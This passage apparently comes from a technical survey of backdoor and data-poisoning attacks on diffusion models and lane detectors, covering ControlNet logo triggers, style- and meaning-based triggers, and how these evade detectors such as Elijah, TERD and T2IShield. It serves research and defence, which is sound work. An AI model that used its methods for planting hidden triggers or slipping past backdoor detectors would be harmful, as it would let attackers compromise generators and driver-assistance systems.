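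At each denoising step, ControlNet reads the partly denoised image $z_t$ and the control map $c$ and computes a set of corrections to the frozen model's internal features. In Zhang and colleagues' design there are 13 of them. One goes to the middle block and twelve go to the skip connections, which carry features from the encoding half of the network to the decoding half. If $h_i$ is the frozen model's own feature at one of these places and $r_i$ is ControlNet's correction, the model continues with

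$$h_i' = h_i + w\,r_i(z_t,t,c),$$

where $w$ is the control weight, a number the user can set. Lapid and Dubin write this more compactly, as the sum of the frozen model's noise estimate and a residual from ControlNet. For an ordinary map, the corrections carry the layout of the picture. If the map contains the logo, they push every step towards the target. The frozen model's weights never change, so someone who compares the main model's file with the official release will find no difference.

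The prompt still goes into the frozen model, where it competes with the corrections. ControlNet's usual training includes blank prompts, which make it easier for the corrections to override the prompt. Lapid and Dubin wanted the target to appear whatever the prompt, but their prompts followed one short template per dataset, such as "A \<ID\> person". The experiments therefore do not show what happens when a long prompt describes something very different.

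### How often the attack worked

Lapid and Dubin used photographs from ImageNet and faces from CelebA-HQ, with 1,000 training images and 100 test images from each. They attacked ControlNets for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2, training each for up to 100 epochs. At a poison rate of 1%, about ten training examples are altered, and training may use each of them up to 100 times. The trigger was the logo of their company, DeepKeep, which was always in the bottom right corner and covered 10% of the image. In a 512×512 image, a square of that area is about 162 pixels wide.

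They counted an output as a success if it passed two tests. An NSFW classifier had to give it a probability above 0.7, and its CLIP similarity to a reference image also had to exceed 0.7. The second test is there so that the network gets no credit for explicit images unrelated to the attacker's target. The ASRs were:

| Images | Model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
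| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

Lapid and Dubin conclude that the attack achieves over 90% ASR with as little as 1% poisoning. At that rate, which is ten altered examples, ASR exceeds 90% in two of the four settings and is exactly 90% in a third, but it is only 64% for faces with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Average ASR is 86% at 1% poisoning, 92% at 5% and 94% at 10%.

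Raising the poison rate did not always raise ASR either. On faces with Stable Diffusion 2, ASR fell from 98% to 74% when the poison rate rose from 1% to 5%. With 100 test images, a measured rate of 64% is compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 73%, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. But a fall of 24 points is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. Training probably varied from run to run, and the results include no repeated runs to show how much.

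The ASR also depends on the success thresholds. On ImageNet with Stable Diffusion 2 and 1% poisoning, the average CLIP similarity for triggered images was 0.76, not far above the cut-off of 0.7, so a slightly stricter cut-off could have reduced the 90% ASR considerably.

The evidence that the backdoor is hard to notice is weaker than the evidence that it works. Lapid and Dubin write that clean inputs give results indistinguishable from an unpoisoned model's, but their table of image quality has no row for an unpoisoned ControlNet. As the poison rate rose from 1% to 10%, the CLIP similarity for clean inputs fell in all four settings, by 0.02 to 0.04 in three of them and from 0.69 to 0.61 on faces with Stable Diffusion 2. Poisoning may therefore cause a small loss of quality that a careful user could measure. They also do not report how often the backdoored models produced explicit images without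 the logo.

### Turning down the control weight

Lapid and Dubin then varied the control weight $w$ from 0.1 to 1.0 in the models with 5% poisoning. They measured the average score from the NSFW classifier instead of ASR, so these results show whether the output was explicit but not whether it matched the target.

Below a weight of 0.4, the score was close to zero in all four settings, so the backdoor was almost inactive. Above 0.5, the score rose sharply in three settings and levelled off by 0.7, with nearly every triggered image explicit. In the fourth, faces with Stable Diffusion 2, it rose more gradually and reached only about 0.65 at full weight.

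The sharp rise probably occurs because each denoising step builds on the previous one, though Lapid and Dubin do not test this explanation. If the corrections are weak, the frozen model can pull the image back towards the prompt at each step. Once they are strong enough to leave traces of the target in the early steps, the later steps sharpen those traces.

The default weight in MMagic, an image-generation toolkit, is 1.0, which offers users no protection because it is well above the point where the backdoor reaches full strength. Lowering it to 0.8 would make almost no difference, and a weight between 0.5 and 0.7 might or might not stop the attack. A weight below 0.4 would have stopped nearly all the explicit images in these tests.

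But the same weight also multiplies the legitimate corrections. At 0.3, the picture follows the user's outlines less closely, and following them is the reason to use ControlNet. Lapid and Dubin did not measure how much control over layout remains at that setting.

A weight of 0.4 is not a safe limit for other ControlNets either. Since the model adds $w\,r_i$, corrections $r_i$ that are twice as large have the same effect at half the weight $w$. An attacker who expects users to lower the weight could train a ControlNet with stronger corrections. Lowering the weight is a reasonable stopgap for someone who has to use an untrusted ControlNet, but it does not remove the backdoor.

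Users can also change how strongly the model follows the prompt, through a separate setting called the guidance scale. The model estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_{uc}$), and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{uc}+\beta\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_{uc}).$$

Whether raising the guidance scale $\beta$ helps the prompt override the logo depends on where the software adds ControlNet's corrections. If it adds them to both estimates, much of their effect cancels in the difference, and a larger $\beta$ mainly strengthens the prompt. If it adds them only to $\epsilon_c$, a larger $\beta$ also strengthens the trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that this second arrangement makes guidance very strong when there is no prompt. Lapid and Dubin did not vary $\beta$, so whether changing it could suppress the backdoor remains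 an open question.

### Fainter logos and fewer steps

The strength of the trigger is the opacity of the logo over the photograph, like $\alpha$ in the formula for stamping a trigger. As Lapid and Dubin raised it from 0.1 to 1.0, the NSFW score rose steeply and levelled off at about 0.4 in three of the four settings. On faces with Stable Diffusion 2, it rose more slowly and stopped at around 0.7. They describe the logo as almost imperceptible up to a strength of 0.3 and increasingly visible beyond about 0.5. An attacker can therefore get close to the full effect with a fairly faint logo, though perhaps not with an invisible one.

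The edge detector can make a faint logo conspicuous. Detectors of the common Canny type draw a line wherever brightness changes by more than a set amount, and a faint border that passes this test becomes as white as a strong one. In the paper's examples, the logo is clear in the edge map even when it is hard to see in the photograph. A user who looks only at the photograph may miss the logo, but has a chance to catch it in the control map, which many programs can display.

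The number of denoising steps made little difference. Between 10 and 100 steps, the score stayed above 0.9 on ImageNet with both models and at about 0.95 or higher on faces with Stable Diffusion 1.5. On faces with Stable Diffusion 2, it varied between 0.5 and 0.7 with no clear trend. ControlNet takes the same map as input at every step, so the trigger is present throughout even a short run. BadDiffusion's trigger is only in the starting noise, and many faster samplers weakened that attack. However, Lapid and Dubin did not vary the type of sampler, so the comparison with BadDiffusion is incomplete.

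One poor training run is a more likely explanation for the weak results on faces than the one they give, which is that Stable Diffusion 2 resists the trigger there. All these tests used the models trained with 5% poisoning, and for faces with Stable Diffusion 2, that model had an ASR of 74%. The same combination reached 98% at a lower poisoning rate and 92% at a higher one.

The study always placed the logo in the same corner, so it cannot show whether position matters. It does not show whether the backdoor would respond to the same logo in the top left corner, or whether a trigger works better in a salient region. Attacks that use diffusion editing to place triggers address the question of salience more directly.

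### A newer model, pose maps and clean retraining

Lapid and Dubin tested no defence in the first version of their paper, from July 2025. The revised version appeared in January 2026 at *Shaping Responsible Synthetic Data in the Era of Foundation Models*, an AAAI workshop without formal proceedings. Papernotes' online summary of that version, *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion*, lists results for a third model, a second kind of control map and one defence.

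The third model, Stable Diffusion XL, was much harder to attack with little poison. On ImageNet, ASR was 8% at a 1% poison rate, 61% at 5% and 78% at 10%. On faces, it was 11%, 100% and 84% at the same rates. Across all three models, only half of the six settings reach 90% at a 1% poison rate. The cause of the difference is unclear. Stable Diffusion XL is larger than the other two models, but it is also a U-Net, so these results provide little evidence about generators built on transformers.

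With pose maps, ASR was 80% at 1% poisoning, 99% at 5% and 74% at 10%. The trigger was a silhouette of a person lying down, which Lapid and Dubin blended into the map. A pose estimator detects only bodies and would probably leave a logo out of the map, so the pose version of the attack seems to require access to the control map, whereas the edge version needs only a photograph. Papernotes attributes the drop at 10%, and similar drops with edge maps, to overfitting, but ordinary variation between training runs could produce the same pattern.

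The defence was to keep training the suspect ControlNet on trusted data at a low learning rate to try to overwrite the backdoor. This cut ASR from 96% to 25% on faces, but only from 100% to 93% on ImageNet. Papernotes attributes the difference to faces resembling one another, so that the training examples push the weights in a consistent direction, while ImageNet's varied pictures do not. If that is right, retraining will work worst for general-purpose ControlNets, which are trained on varied pictures.

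### Requiring two triggers

*Control ControlNet* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) described an attack on ControlNet before Lapid and Dubin did. That attack combines a trigger in the control map with one in the prompt. It poisons about 5% of the training data and also alters the text encoder, so the victim has to install two tampered components. Lapid and Dubin add evidence that a trigger in the map is enough on its own, with no change to the text encoder.

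Pan and colleagues chose ordinary words as text triggers. In their example, they retrained the text encoder so that "a kitty" has almost the same meaning as "a dog", while "a cat" keeps its own. The training loss gave a weight of 0.7 to learning the new meaning and 0.3 to preserving the old one. They then trained the ControlNet on examples with both triggers. With 1,000 triggered inputs per test, ASR was 96.9% for cat pictures with depth maps, 97.6% for pixel art with edge maps and 99.1% for everyday scenes with masks. The quality of ordinary images fell, with FID rising by 5% for the cats, 25% for the everyday scenes and 47% for the pixel art.

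They also tried each trigger alone. For the cats, ASR dropped to about 16% with either one. For the pixel art, it was still 64% with one trigger and 76% with the other, so that backdoor did not strictly need both. When a backdoor does need both, the attacker can use a common word without users setting off the backdoor every time they type it. A defender who tests suspicious prompts and control maps separately would then usually see nothing wrong.

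## Style and meaning as triggers

In the attacks so far, the attacker adds something to an ordinary input, such as a patch, a faint pattern or a logo, which a defender may be able to find and remove. But a trigger can also be a property of the whole input, such as the style of a picture or the meaning of a request. The defender then can't remove the trigger without changing what the user asked for. The drawback for the attacker is that innocent inputs may have the same property.

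### Painting style as the trigger

*Gungnir* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attacks image-to-image generation, where the model starts from a user's picture, as in SDEdit. If the picture is in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the backdoored model produces the attacker's target image, whatever the picture shows. The model should handle pictures in other styles normally.

The poisoned examples were everyday scenes from MS COCO, restyled with Stable Diffusion XL and IP-Adapter, an add-on that copies the style of a reference image. There were 5,000 pictures in each of four styles, and the main tests used the Van Gogh style at a poison rate of 5%. The attack targeted Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 and Realistic Vision 4.0, and one pass through the training data was enough to plant the backdoor.

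Pan and colleagues first tried ordinary backdoor training, pairing styled pictures with the target image and using the usual denoising loss. The model did not learn the backdoor, and its normal output became much worse. They believe that the varied content of the pictures kept the network from learning their common style.

A style trigger may also have a more basic problem in image-to-image generation, where the network receives only one noisy picture. If that picture is a noisy version of the target, the style is missing. If it is a noisy version of the styled picture, the usual loss only trains the network to restore the styled picture. The inpainting model that Li and colleagues attacked avoids this problem because it has a separate input for the photograph, which supplies the trigger while the model learns to denoise the target.

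Their first change keeps the styled picture as the input but gives the network a different answer to learn. They call it reconstructing-adversarial noise. For a noisy styled picture $x_t$, a target image $y$ and conditioning $a$, the loss is

$$\big\|(x_t-y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,a,t)\big\|^2 .$$

Instead of the noise, the network now estimates the whole difference between the current picture and the target. The sampler treats this estimate as noise and subtracts a little of it at each step. With $c_t$ as in the ordinary reverse process, that gives

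$$x_{t-1}=\frac{x_t-c_t(x_t-y)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}+\sigma_t z=\frac{(1-c_t)\,x_t+c_t\,y}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}+\sigma_t z .$$

Each step replaces a small share $c_t$ of the current picture with the target. When Pan and colleagues reduced the target's weight in the loss to 0.3 or less, training collapsed.

At full weight, this change made the model produce the target for every input. At the noisiest steps, a Van Gogh painting and a photograph are both almost pure noise, so the network cannot distinguish them and learns to treat noise as the trigger.

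The second change, short-term timesteps-retention, restricts the poisoning to steps 1 to $T_b$, the last steps of generation, where there is little noise and the style is still recognizable. At the noisier steps, the network trains only on ordinary examples. A larger $T_b$ makes the attack succeed more often, but also lowers the quality of ordinary images and makes other inputs more likely to activate the backdoor.

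### A detection rate of zero

Gungnir's attack success rate was 61.5%, compared with 90% for TrojDiff, 99.5% for VillanDiffusion and 97.3% for Rickrolling, an attack that hides look-alike letters in the prompt. These attacks target different kinds of model, so Gungnir's style trigger may not fully explain its lower rate.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge the low ASR as the main limitation. They attribute it partly to the limit on $T_b$ and partly to the models' limited ability to capture style, since a picture that does not resemble Van Gogh's style closely enough does not trigger the backdoor. When they added IP-Adapter during generation to make the style more consistent, ASR rose significantly.

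Pan and colleagues gave two detectors, Elijah and TERD, 50 trigger images each, along with their prompts and the resulting target images, but neither detected any of the backdoored models. In the same comparison, Elijah detected 98% of VillanDiffusion's backdoors and TERD detected all of them.

Both detectors look for a fixed pattern, which Gungnir does not use. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) searches for one that shifts the model's output when added to the starting noise, and it examines only the noisiest step. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes its first estimate of the pattern near the noisiest steps. Gungnir starts from ordinary noise and leaves those steps unpoisoned. The 0% detection rate therefore shows a gap in what these detectors cover, but it is little evidence of how hard the backdoor would be to find with a method designed for it. The abstract of the August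 2026 conference version of *Gungnir* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the detection rate as "extremely low" instead of 0%.

Pan and colleagues also tried to erase the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on pictures in five styles, one of which was the trigger. The backdoor survived limited fine-tuning, and they report that removing it completely takes far more data and computation than planting it.

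The description of the triggered pictures as "perceptually indistinguishable from clean images" is misleading, because anyone can see that a picture imitates Van Gogh. The style is unlikely to raise suspicion, though, since people have many ordinary reasons to upload such a picture.

### Asking for a Van Gogh

The backdoor also works when there is no starting picture. If a user asks for a harbour in the style of Van Gogh, the noisy early steps run normally and produce a rough picture in that style. When generation reaches the poisoned steps, the network detects the style in the half-finished picture and steers it towards the target. Pan and colleagues observed this in text-to-image generation without any further training, and ASR rose with $T_b$. They found that the attack also works for inpainting.

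They present this as a strength, because any wording that leads the model to produce the style activates the backdoor, so a defender has no trigger phrase to block. But it is a serious weakness for an attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden. An attacker who chooses Van Gogh has to expect ordinary users to ask for Van Gogh, whereas the single-pixel trigger in the BadNets digit test could not appear by accident. A user who repeatedly gets the same unrelated picture has good reason to report the model.

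This risk would be lower with a rarer style or with a second trigger, as in the ControlNet attack that combines a control map with a prompt. Pan and colleagues show successful examples with three other styles (animation, fairy tale and cyberpunk), but it is unclear how similar another painter's work has to be to Van Gogh's to set off the backdoor.

### One scene in many wordings

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) presents SemBD, an attack triggered by the meaning of a prompt rather than its exact wording. In one example, both "A butterfly was chased by the cat in the yard" and "In the backyard, this cat ran after a butterfly" produce an image of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars.

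SemBD needs no poisoned images. The attacker edits the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, which turn the encoded prompt into the keys and values of cross-attention, and leaves the rest of the model alone. Let $c_i$ be the encoded versions of 11 paraphrases of the trigger scene, $c_y$ the encoded target prompt, and $s_j$ the encoded fragments of the paraphrases. The attacker minimises

$$\sum_{W\in\{W_k,W_v\}}\alpha_W\Big(\sum_i\big\|Wc_i-W^{0}c_y\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\big\|Ws_j-W^{0}s_j\big\|^2\Big),$$

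where $W^0$ is the original matrix and $\alpha_W$ is a weight. The first part makes the edited model treat each paraphrase as if it were the target prompt. The second makes it treat incomplete versions of the scene, such as "the cat in the yard", as it did before.

The edit also affects paraphrases outside the 11 because the text encoder gives similar vectors to prompts with similar meanings. For two encoded prompts $c$ and $c'$,

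$$\|W_vc-W_vc'\|\le\|W_v\|\,\|c-c'\|,$$

so if the prompts are close together, their values are too, and the same holds for the keys. With only a few paraphrases, the edit covers too little of the surrounding region, and ASR was low or unstable.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 100 new paraphrases written by GPT-5. ASR was 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and across six random seeds it averaged 99.95% on that model and 99.8% on Stable Diffusion XL. For four other pairs of trigger and target, ASR was at least 98.9%. Ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a slightly better FID than before the attack (23.8 against 24.5) but matched their prompts slightly less well. Fine-tuning on clean data left ASR above 90%. Pruning, which deletes some of the model's weights, stopped the attack only when it removed half of them, which raised FID to 47.5.

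Four detection methods, including two versions of T2IShield, flagged between 2% and 26% of the triggered prompts. They also flagged 5% to 19% of prompts given to a clean model, so they could hardly detect the backdoor, but they flagged 69% to 99% of VillanDiffusion's triggered prompts.

The method of planting the backdoor, as well as the trigger, may make the attack harder to detect. EvilEdit, an earlier attack that also edits the model's weights but uses a fixed phrase as its trigger, had detection rates of 11% to 37%.

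The target matters even more for T2IShield, which detects triggered prompts by their unusually consistent attention patterns. Chen and colleagues chose targets with several objects, such as an astronaut, a horse and a backpack, to spread the model's attention. With a single-object target, the two versions of T2IShield detected 100% and 98% of the triggered prompts. An attacker who wants one particular object to appear would therefore lose much of the attack's stealth.

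### Near misses

The second part of SemBD's loss exists to prevent accidents. Without it, incomplete prompts set off the backdoor about 80% of the time. At the recommended setting of $\lambda=0.5$, that rate fell to 3.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5.7% on Stable Diffusion XL. But these prompts came from the same kind of fragments that the attack learns to ignore. Chen and colleagues also tested complete sentences that were close to the trigger scene, and some of those set off the backdoor far more often:

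| Change to the scene | Example | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cat | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No chase | "The cat near the backyard is with a tiny butterfly" | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No butterfly | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0% | 0% |
| No yard | "A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly" | 17.8% | 30.0% |
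| Different animal | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | A jet in a cloudy sky | 0% | 0% |

The trigger's boundary is therefore blurred and does not closely match human judgement. On Stable Diffusion XL, leaving out the cat set off the backdoor more often than leaving out the yard, although a cat chasing a butterfly is much closer to the original scene than a butterfly on its own.

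These rates also leave out the most obvious accident, an innocent user asking for exactly the trigger scene. Few people will ask for a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, but another of Chen and colleagues' triggers is a bird sitting on a branch in a tree, which they paired with a child holding a gun in a school. Many people might ask for a bird on a branch, and almost all of them would get the target scene instead.

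### A patch tied to the model's representation

In the third attack, the trigger is again a small patch, but the attacker ties it to the model's internal description of the image. *BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a self-supervised diffusion model, which learns from unlabelled images both to generate pictures and to describe them in a compact form that other systems can use. The model cuts an image into tiles of 16×16 pixels and reduces the 768 values in each tile to 48 numbers using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most. It adds noise to those numbers and converts them back into an image, and a transformer then removes the noise.

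The attacker stamps the patch in the bottom right corner of a photograph and computes its PCA description $z_P$. The attack then shifts this description onto that of the target image, $z_T$:

$$z_P+\Delta z=z_T,\qquad \Delta z=z_T-z_P .$$

Training teaches the model to produce the target from the shifted description. An extra term in the loss keeps the internal features of different images spread out, which helps keep the poisoned examples from standing out statistically.

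At a 5% poison rate, ASR was between 86.8% and 94.7% across five combinations of training and test data. Elijah detected 5% to 18% of the backdoors as the poison rate rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 82% to 100% of BadDiffusion's backdoors. TERD detected 4% to 7% of triggered inputs, compared with 77% to 85% of BadDiffusion's. A third method, DisDet, which compares the statistics of clean and triggered inputs, did little better than chance.

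The formula suggests that methods looking for a fixed pattern fail because $\Delta z$, the difference between the target and the photograph, changes with every photograph. Wang and colleagues add that the backdoor's effect is spread over many denoising steps and parts of the model. However, a person or program inspecting the input could still find the patch in the corner of the image.

The experiments are weaker evidence of a hidden response than these figures suggest. According to the supplement to *BadRSSD* (2026), the attack also shifts the description when the finished model is in use. The attacker therefore has to control the code that prepares the image, much as one version of TrojDiff needs modified sampling code. After a complete shift, the model receives the target's own description with noise added, and even a clean model might restore the target from that.

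The training loss formula includes a penalty on any difference between $z_P+\Delta z$ and $z_T$, which are equal by definition, so the penalty should have no effect. Yet removing the part of the loss that contains it cut ASR from 94.7% to 62.2%, so the code probably differs from the formula. In the paper's examples on small images, the target was only partly formed at a 5% poison rate and complete at 10% to 20%.

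### Reliability, accidents and possible defences

SemBD is the most reliable of the three attacks, probably because the text encoder turns the prompt's meaning into a precise vector before generation starts. Gungnir's network has to recognise a style in a noisy picture and can act on it only in the last steps. BadRSSD's ASR is between the two, but the shift in the description may account for much of it. The measures also differ, since Gungnir and BadRSSD aim for one exact image and SemBD for any picture of the target scene.

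BadRSSD is probably the least likely to be triggered by accident, because ordinary photographs rarely contain the patch. With the other two, the attacker can lower the risk by choosing an unusual style or scene, but cannot remove it. Their triggers are flexible, which makes them hard to block but also allows innocent inputs to activate them.

A defender could use the same flexibility to search for Gungnir by running the model on pictures in many styles and checking whether pictures with different content ever produce the same output. If each picture in the trigger style has a 61.5% chance of producing the target, independently of the others, then ten such pictures have a 99.9% chance of producing it at least twice. The defender would still have to include the trigger style, so the search could miss an obscure one.

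A defender can't search for SemBD in this way because there are far too many possible scenes. Someone with a copy of the original model could compare the attention matrices, although benign fine-tuning can change them too. A defender could also check outputs while the model is in use. *BlackMirror* (2026) compares each image with its prompt, then tests whether any mismatch persists when the prompt varies. An astronaut in place of a cat is an obvious mismatch, and it should persist when the defender rewords the prompt because SemBD responds to paraphrases. This method doesn't need a fixed trigger or access to the model's weights, but it can detect the attack only after someone has used a triggering prompt.

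Tests of newer defences do not yet fully cover these attacks. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) tests its method on five attacks, all of which use a fixed character, word or phrase as the trigger.

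## Using diffusion editing to place triggers in chosen regions

An attacker can also use a clean diffusion model to add triggers to another model's training images. A mask lets the attacker choose where the trigger goes, including a region that strongly influences the victim model. Such an attack is nearly the reverse of salient conditional diffusion, which finds influential regions in order to clean them.

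### Choosing a spot on the road

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, attacked lane detectors, which find lane lines in camera images for driver-assistance systems. Their method, DBALD, paints a patch of mud or a traffic cone onto the road in some training images and changes the lane labels to suit the attacker. They tried to make the detector miss every lane, shift every lane sideways by 60 pixels, or rotate the lanes by 9 degrees. The attacker needs access to the training data and must know which detector the victim will train.

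To choose the spot, the attacker outlines the road with a segmentation model and slides a window over it, which gives 100 to 400 possible positions. A clean detector of the same design as the victim's then supplies a score for each pixel $(i,j)$ of an image $x$ with colour channels $k$:

$$M(i,j)=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_{i,j,k}}\right| .$$

A pixel scores highly if a small change to it would change the detector's loss $\mathcal L$ a lot. The trigger goes in the window with the highest scores. For the disappearance attack, $\mathcal L$ is the loss for whether a lane exists. For the other two attacks, it is the loss for where the lane runs, so the best place for the trigger in a photograph can depend on the target.

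Liao and colleagues call this map an attention heatmap. They decided against Grad-CAM because it suits pure classification, while a lane detector also predicts coordinates. Their heatmap is still technically a saliency map, but it measures influence on the loss instead of on one output. It also measures the effect of tiny changes to a pixel, whereas mud replaces the pixel altogether. The attack ignores high scores outside the road, so it selects the most salient patch of road for a clean detector, which may not be the most salient region of the whole image.

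### Painting the mud

The attack paints the trigger with UltraEdit, an existing diffusion editor that follows written instructions, such as to add a small traffic cone. A mask of 40×40 pixels marks the place. If $m$ is 1 on the part of the image that stays, as in the RePaint formula, the denoising steps alternate between two rules:

$$z_{t-1}=\begin{cases} m\odot k+(1-m)\odot u & \text{if } t \text{ is even,}\\ u & \text{if } t \text{ is odd.}\end{cases}$$

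Here $u$ is the editor's output for that step and $k$ is the original photograph in compressed form. The published formula has the starting noise in place of $k$, but the accompanying text describes the original image, and pasting in noise would destroy the scene.

The editor restores everything outside the mask on even steps, but on odd steps it denoises the whole image so that the new object and its surroundings can adjust to each other. Restoring the surroundings at every step would protect the scene better but could leave a visible seam. RePaint restores the surroundings at every step and relies on repeated steps to blend the two parts.

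Without further controls, the whole-image steps also sometimes bent lane markings near the mask or left vehicles incomplete. Liao and colleagues therefore penalise changes to the lane markings and to the structure of the surrounding scene during editing. When they removed the lane penalty, the detection score from a forensic tool for generated images rose from 2.5 to 12.1. Without the scene penalty, it rose to 14.5.

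### How well the lane attack worked

The main tests used mud at a 10% poison rate. On CULane, a dataset of complex urban driving scenes, the averages over the three targets were:

| Detector | Clean accuracy before poisoning | Clean accuracy after DBALD | ASR of DBALD | ASR of best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.0% | 74.2% | 76.4% | 63.7% |
| ADNet | 85.5% | 82.4% | 66.5% | 63.3% |
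| SCNN | 69.8% | 68.8% | 70.7% | 67.1% |
| RESA | 79.0% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 69.1% |

On TuSimple, a dataset of simpler highway scenes, ASR was between 81% and 95%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Across both datasets, DBALD beat the best earlier attack by an average of 5.8 points. The abstract gives an improvement of 10.87 points, presumably from a comparison that includes weaker attacks. DBALD may also have benefited from a larger trigger. Its mask covers 1,600 pixels, though the mud need not fill it, while the earlier attacks altered 900.

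Even a clean detector would have an ASR above zero on these attacks. For the disappearance attack, ASR is the share of lanes that the detector misses, and a clean detector misses some. For the other two, it appears to be the share of lane points within 20 pixels of where the attacker wants them. A rotation of 9 degrees barely moves the points near the pivot, so some of a clean detector's points would count too. Liao and colleagues give no ASR for a clean detector, so it is hard to tell how much of a figure such as 65% is due to the backdoor.

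The attack needs fairly little poisoned data. With the sideways shift as the target, a 1% poisoning rate gave an ASR of 64% on LaneATT and 68% on RESA, compared with 74% and 77% at a 10% rate. The attack also worked in physical tests, though less often. The ASR was 57% over 100 images with real cones on closed roads, by day and by night, and 62% over 50 images with real mud. Simulated rain, blur and occlusion lowered the ASR for cones to between 45% and 49%.

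The best of three forensic tools flagged only 2.7% of the CULane images in which DBALD had painted mud, compared with 59.3% for BadLANE, an earlier attack that scatters mud-like spots over the road. But the same tool flagged only 2.6% of images with a plain white BadNets square. It looks for traces of image generation, so its results are weak evidence of whether a person would notice a trigger. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL flagged 3% of a sample of mud images and 6% of cone images. Liao and colleagues argue that people would also miss the mud, but they report no test with human inspectors.

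Two common defences did poorly. Retraining the backdoored LaneATT detector on clean data for 50 epochs cut ASR only from 74% to 64%. Pruning 400 of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer cut ASR to 16%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 74% to 21%.

Real traffic cones on the road can also activate the backdoor by accident, which is a problem for the attacker. The attack therefore compares each new trigger with ordinary objects in the dataset and rejects it if it looks too similar to them. Even so, Liao and colleagues put the false-positive rate of this check at 8.2% on clean data.

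### Logos and fragments in training pictures

Masked editing can also poison training data for image generators. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used it to make text-to-image models add a company's logo to pictures whose prompts never mention it. The attack uses no trigger, so it is data poisoning but not a backdoor in the strict sense. It relies on diffusion models' tendency to learn whatever recurs in their training images. When the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on varied scenes that all contained the same toy, with captions that left it out, the toy appeared in every picture they generated from plain prompts.

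In the attack by Jang and colleagues, the attacker first trains a diffusion model to generate a logo. The model then makes repeated light edits to each training photograph, as in SDEdit, until the logo appears somewhere, perhaps on a backpack or a mug. A detector locates the logo and creates a mask, which is used to inpaint the logo at the same place in the original photograph. The region therefore depends on where the diffusion model tends to generate the logo, and the attack doesn't use a saliency map of the victim model. Jang and colleagues suggest choosing regions that attract less attention when the attack has to be stealthier.

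People rejected at most 1.5% of the poisoned images as unsuitable for training, about the same as for the originals. However, the attack requires poisoning a large share of the training images. On a set of high-quality generated images, the logo appeared in 10.5% of the victim model's outputs when a quarter of the training images contained it, and in 45% when all of them did. FLUX, a transformer-based generator, included the logo in 24% of its outputs when all the training images were poisoned.

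A text trigger makes the attack far more efficient. When only pictures of backpacks contained the logo, a 5% poison rate was enough to put it in 48.5% of the test images. A defender can also look for the repeated logo. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o had trouble spotting it in single pictures but could pick out the repeated pattern when shown several together.

An earlier attack, SilentBadDiffusion, instead kept one object and used inpainting to generate everything else. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) designed it in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* to make a model reproduce a copyrighted picture that was not in its training data. A language model that can read images names the picture's salient parts, and a segmentation model cuts them out. An inpainting model then paints a new scene around each part, with a caption that includes the part's name. If a copy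 detector finds the result too similar to the original, the attacker generates it again.

A prompt that combines the names of the parts acts as the trigger, causing the victim's model to reassemble them. "Salient" here describes what a language model selects to name in a picture, so it is closer in meaning to "conspicuous" than to "influential". Wang and colleagues found that more advanced versions of Stable Diffusion needed fewer fine-tuning steps to reproduce the picture, which they attribute to those versions being better at combining concepts.

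### Poisons made without a mask

Diffusion models can also help an attacker who does not choose a region at all. Clean-label attacks usually start from randomly selected photographs and alter them slightly, but some photographs make much better raw material than others. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, therefore generate the starting images, steering the diffusion model weakly with the attack's own loss. For an image $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$, this loss is

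$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(x_i,y_i),\ \nabla_\theta\mathcal L(x\oplus r,t)\big).$$

The loss is low if training on the correctly labelled image would push a classifier's weights in nearly the same direction as training on triggered images with the attacker's label. The classifier can therefore learn the backdoor from images that don't contain the trigger. An existing attack then makes small changes to the images, and the attacker keeps those with the lowest loss. The trigger is a small patch that appears only when the trained classifier is in use, so searching the training images for a suspicious region would find nothing.

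On CIFAR-10, poisoning 25 of 50,000 images gave an ASR of 35%, compared with 13% for the best earlier attack. With 50 poisoned images, the ASR was 48%, compared with 29% for the earlier attack. People classified the generated starting images correctly 96.8% of the time, compared with 93% for real photographs, so the labels would not look wrong to an inspector. When the victim used a different type of network from the one the attacker had planned for, the average ASR with 50 images fell to 21%.

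Souri and colleagues overstate their results when they write that their attacks bypass all seven defences they tested. Spectral signatures, a method that discards training images with unusual internal features, cut the attack success rate from 48% to 16% and lowered accuracy by two points. Four other defences reduced the success rate to between 24% and 30%. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, had no effect.

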